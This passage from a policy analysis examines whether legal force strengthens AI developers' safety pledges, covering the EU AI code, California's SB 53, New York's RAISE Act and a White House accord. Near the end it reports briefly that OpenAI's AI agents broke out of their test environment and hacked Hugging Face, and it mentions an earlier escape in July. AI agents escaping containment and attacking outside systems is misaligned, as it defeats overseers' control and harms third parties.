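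A signatory can point to the code as evidence that it complies with the act. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them, and can expect more questions. Signing alone doesn't prove compliance, because the company must also do what the code requires.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code by the time the act's duties took effect in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Meta still has the same duties under the act.

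Unlike outside trackers, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. If the office finds a serious risk, the Commission can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. During the first year, the office treated signatories that had not yet fully implemented the code as acting in good faith. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines, up to a maximum of €600 million for a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion.

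This provides for verification in the strict sense, but the public may see little of it. Signatories give their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, and have to publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Mistral had published no safety framework by June 2026, but if its models are powerful enough to fall under the code's safety chapter, the AI Office may have an unpublished one.

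### Whether legal force makes promises weaker

A common argument against giving pledges legal force is that lawyers will take over the drafting. Companies may promise a lot when they risk only embarrassment, but the threat of a fine gives them good reason to promise the minimum and qualify it.

Lawmakers softened both state laws. A California State Assembly analysis lists changes to SB 53 that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception, and narrowed certain types of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Without the last change, the law might have covered escapes like the one in July more easily. New York cut its maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Governor Kathy Hochul had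 complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Even a weakened law is stricter than no law, and these changes don't show that companies promised less.

In February 2026, less than two months after California's SB 53 made it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own framework, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The timing is consistent with a wish to reduce legal risk, but Anthropic gave other reasons. It had also published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. If the law binds Anthropic only to the compliance framework, deleting the pause from the voluntary policy did little to reduce its legal risk.

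Google and OpenAI made some of their safeguards depend on competitors' behaviour months before Newsom signed the law, in February and April 2025 respectively. They may have anticipated the law, since its sponsor had introduced the bill in January, but competition is a simpler explanation. The clearest sign of legal caution is OpenAI's narrower reading of its rule on GPT-5.3-Codex, although OpenAI says it only explained what the rule had always meant.

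The carmakers' privacy principles are a counterexample. The industry invited the FTC to enforce them, reviewed them more than once and kept the firm wording on warrants, even though eight companies weren't following it. Companies apparently don't weaken a promise if they don't expect anyone to enforce it.

Separating a company's public ambitions from its legal duties could let it set demanding voluntary goals without risking a fine for missing them, while regulators enforced a more modest document. The danger is that customers hear about the ambitious document and assume it is the binding one.

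A law that punishes companies for breaking rules they wrote themselves puts the most legal risk on the company with the most cautious rules and very little on a company with vague ones. The European code avoids much of this problem because every signatory makes the same promises, which outside experts drafted. Its requirements go further than the Seoul commitments did, but most of the leading American developers signed it. The drawback is that a company can refuse to sign, as Meta did, though this matters less than it would for an ordinary pledge because the AI Act applies to Meta regardless.

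American states could also set minimum standards for what a framework must contain. New York's new office may be able to do this through its rules. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company was rewriting its safety rules after its AI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. An expert told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might want to prevent a catastrophe but could also benefit if stricter rules held back its competitors.

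### Whether the White House accord could become binding

The accord was still voluntary in early December 2026. Members of Congress had proposed laws to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had passed. The White House had urged Congress to override state AI laws, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). If Congress overrode these laws without replacing them, American companies would lose their clearest legal duty to follow their own safety frameworks. SB 53 includes a clause giving federal law precedence.

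Some of the accord's promises could still become legally enforceable without a new statute. If a signatory told customers it had hired an independent auditor when it had not, the FTC could pursue it for making a false factual claim. If a company wrote the accord's controls into its California framework and then ignored them, the state's attorney general could seek a fine. Neither kind of enforcement would stop a company from setting low targets for its controls.
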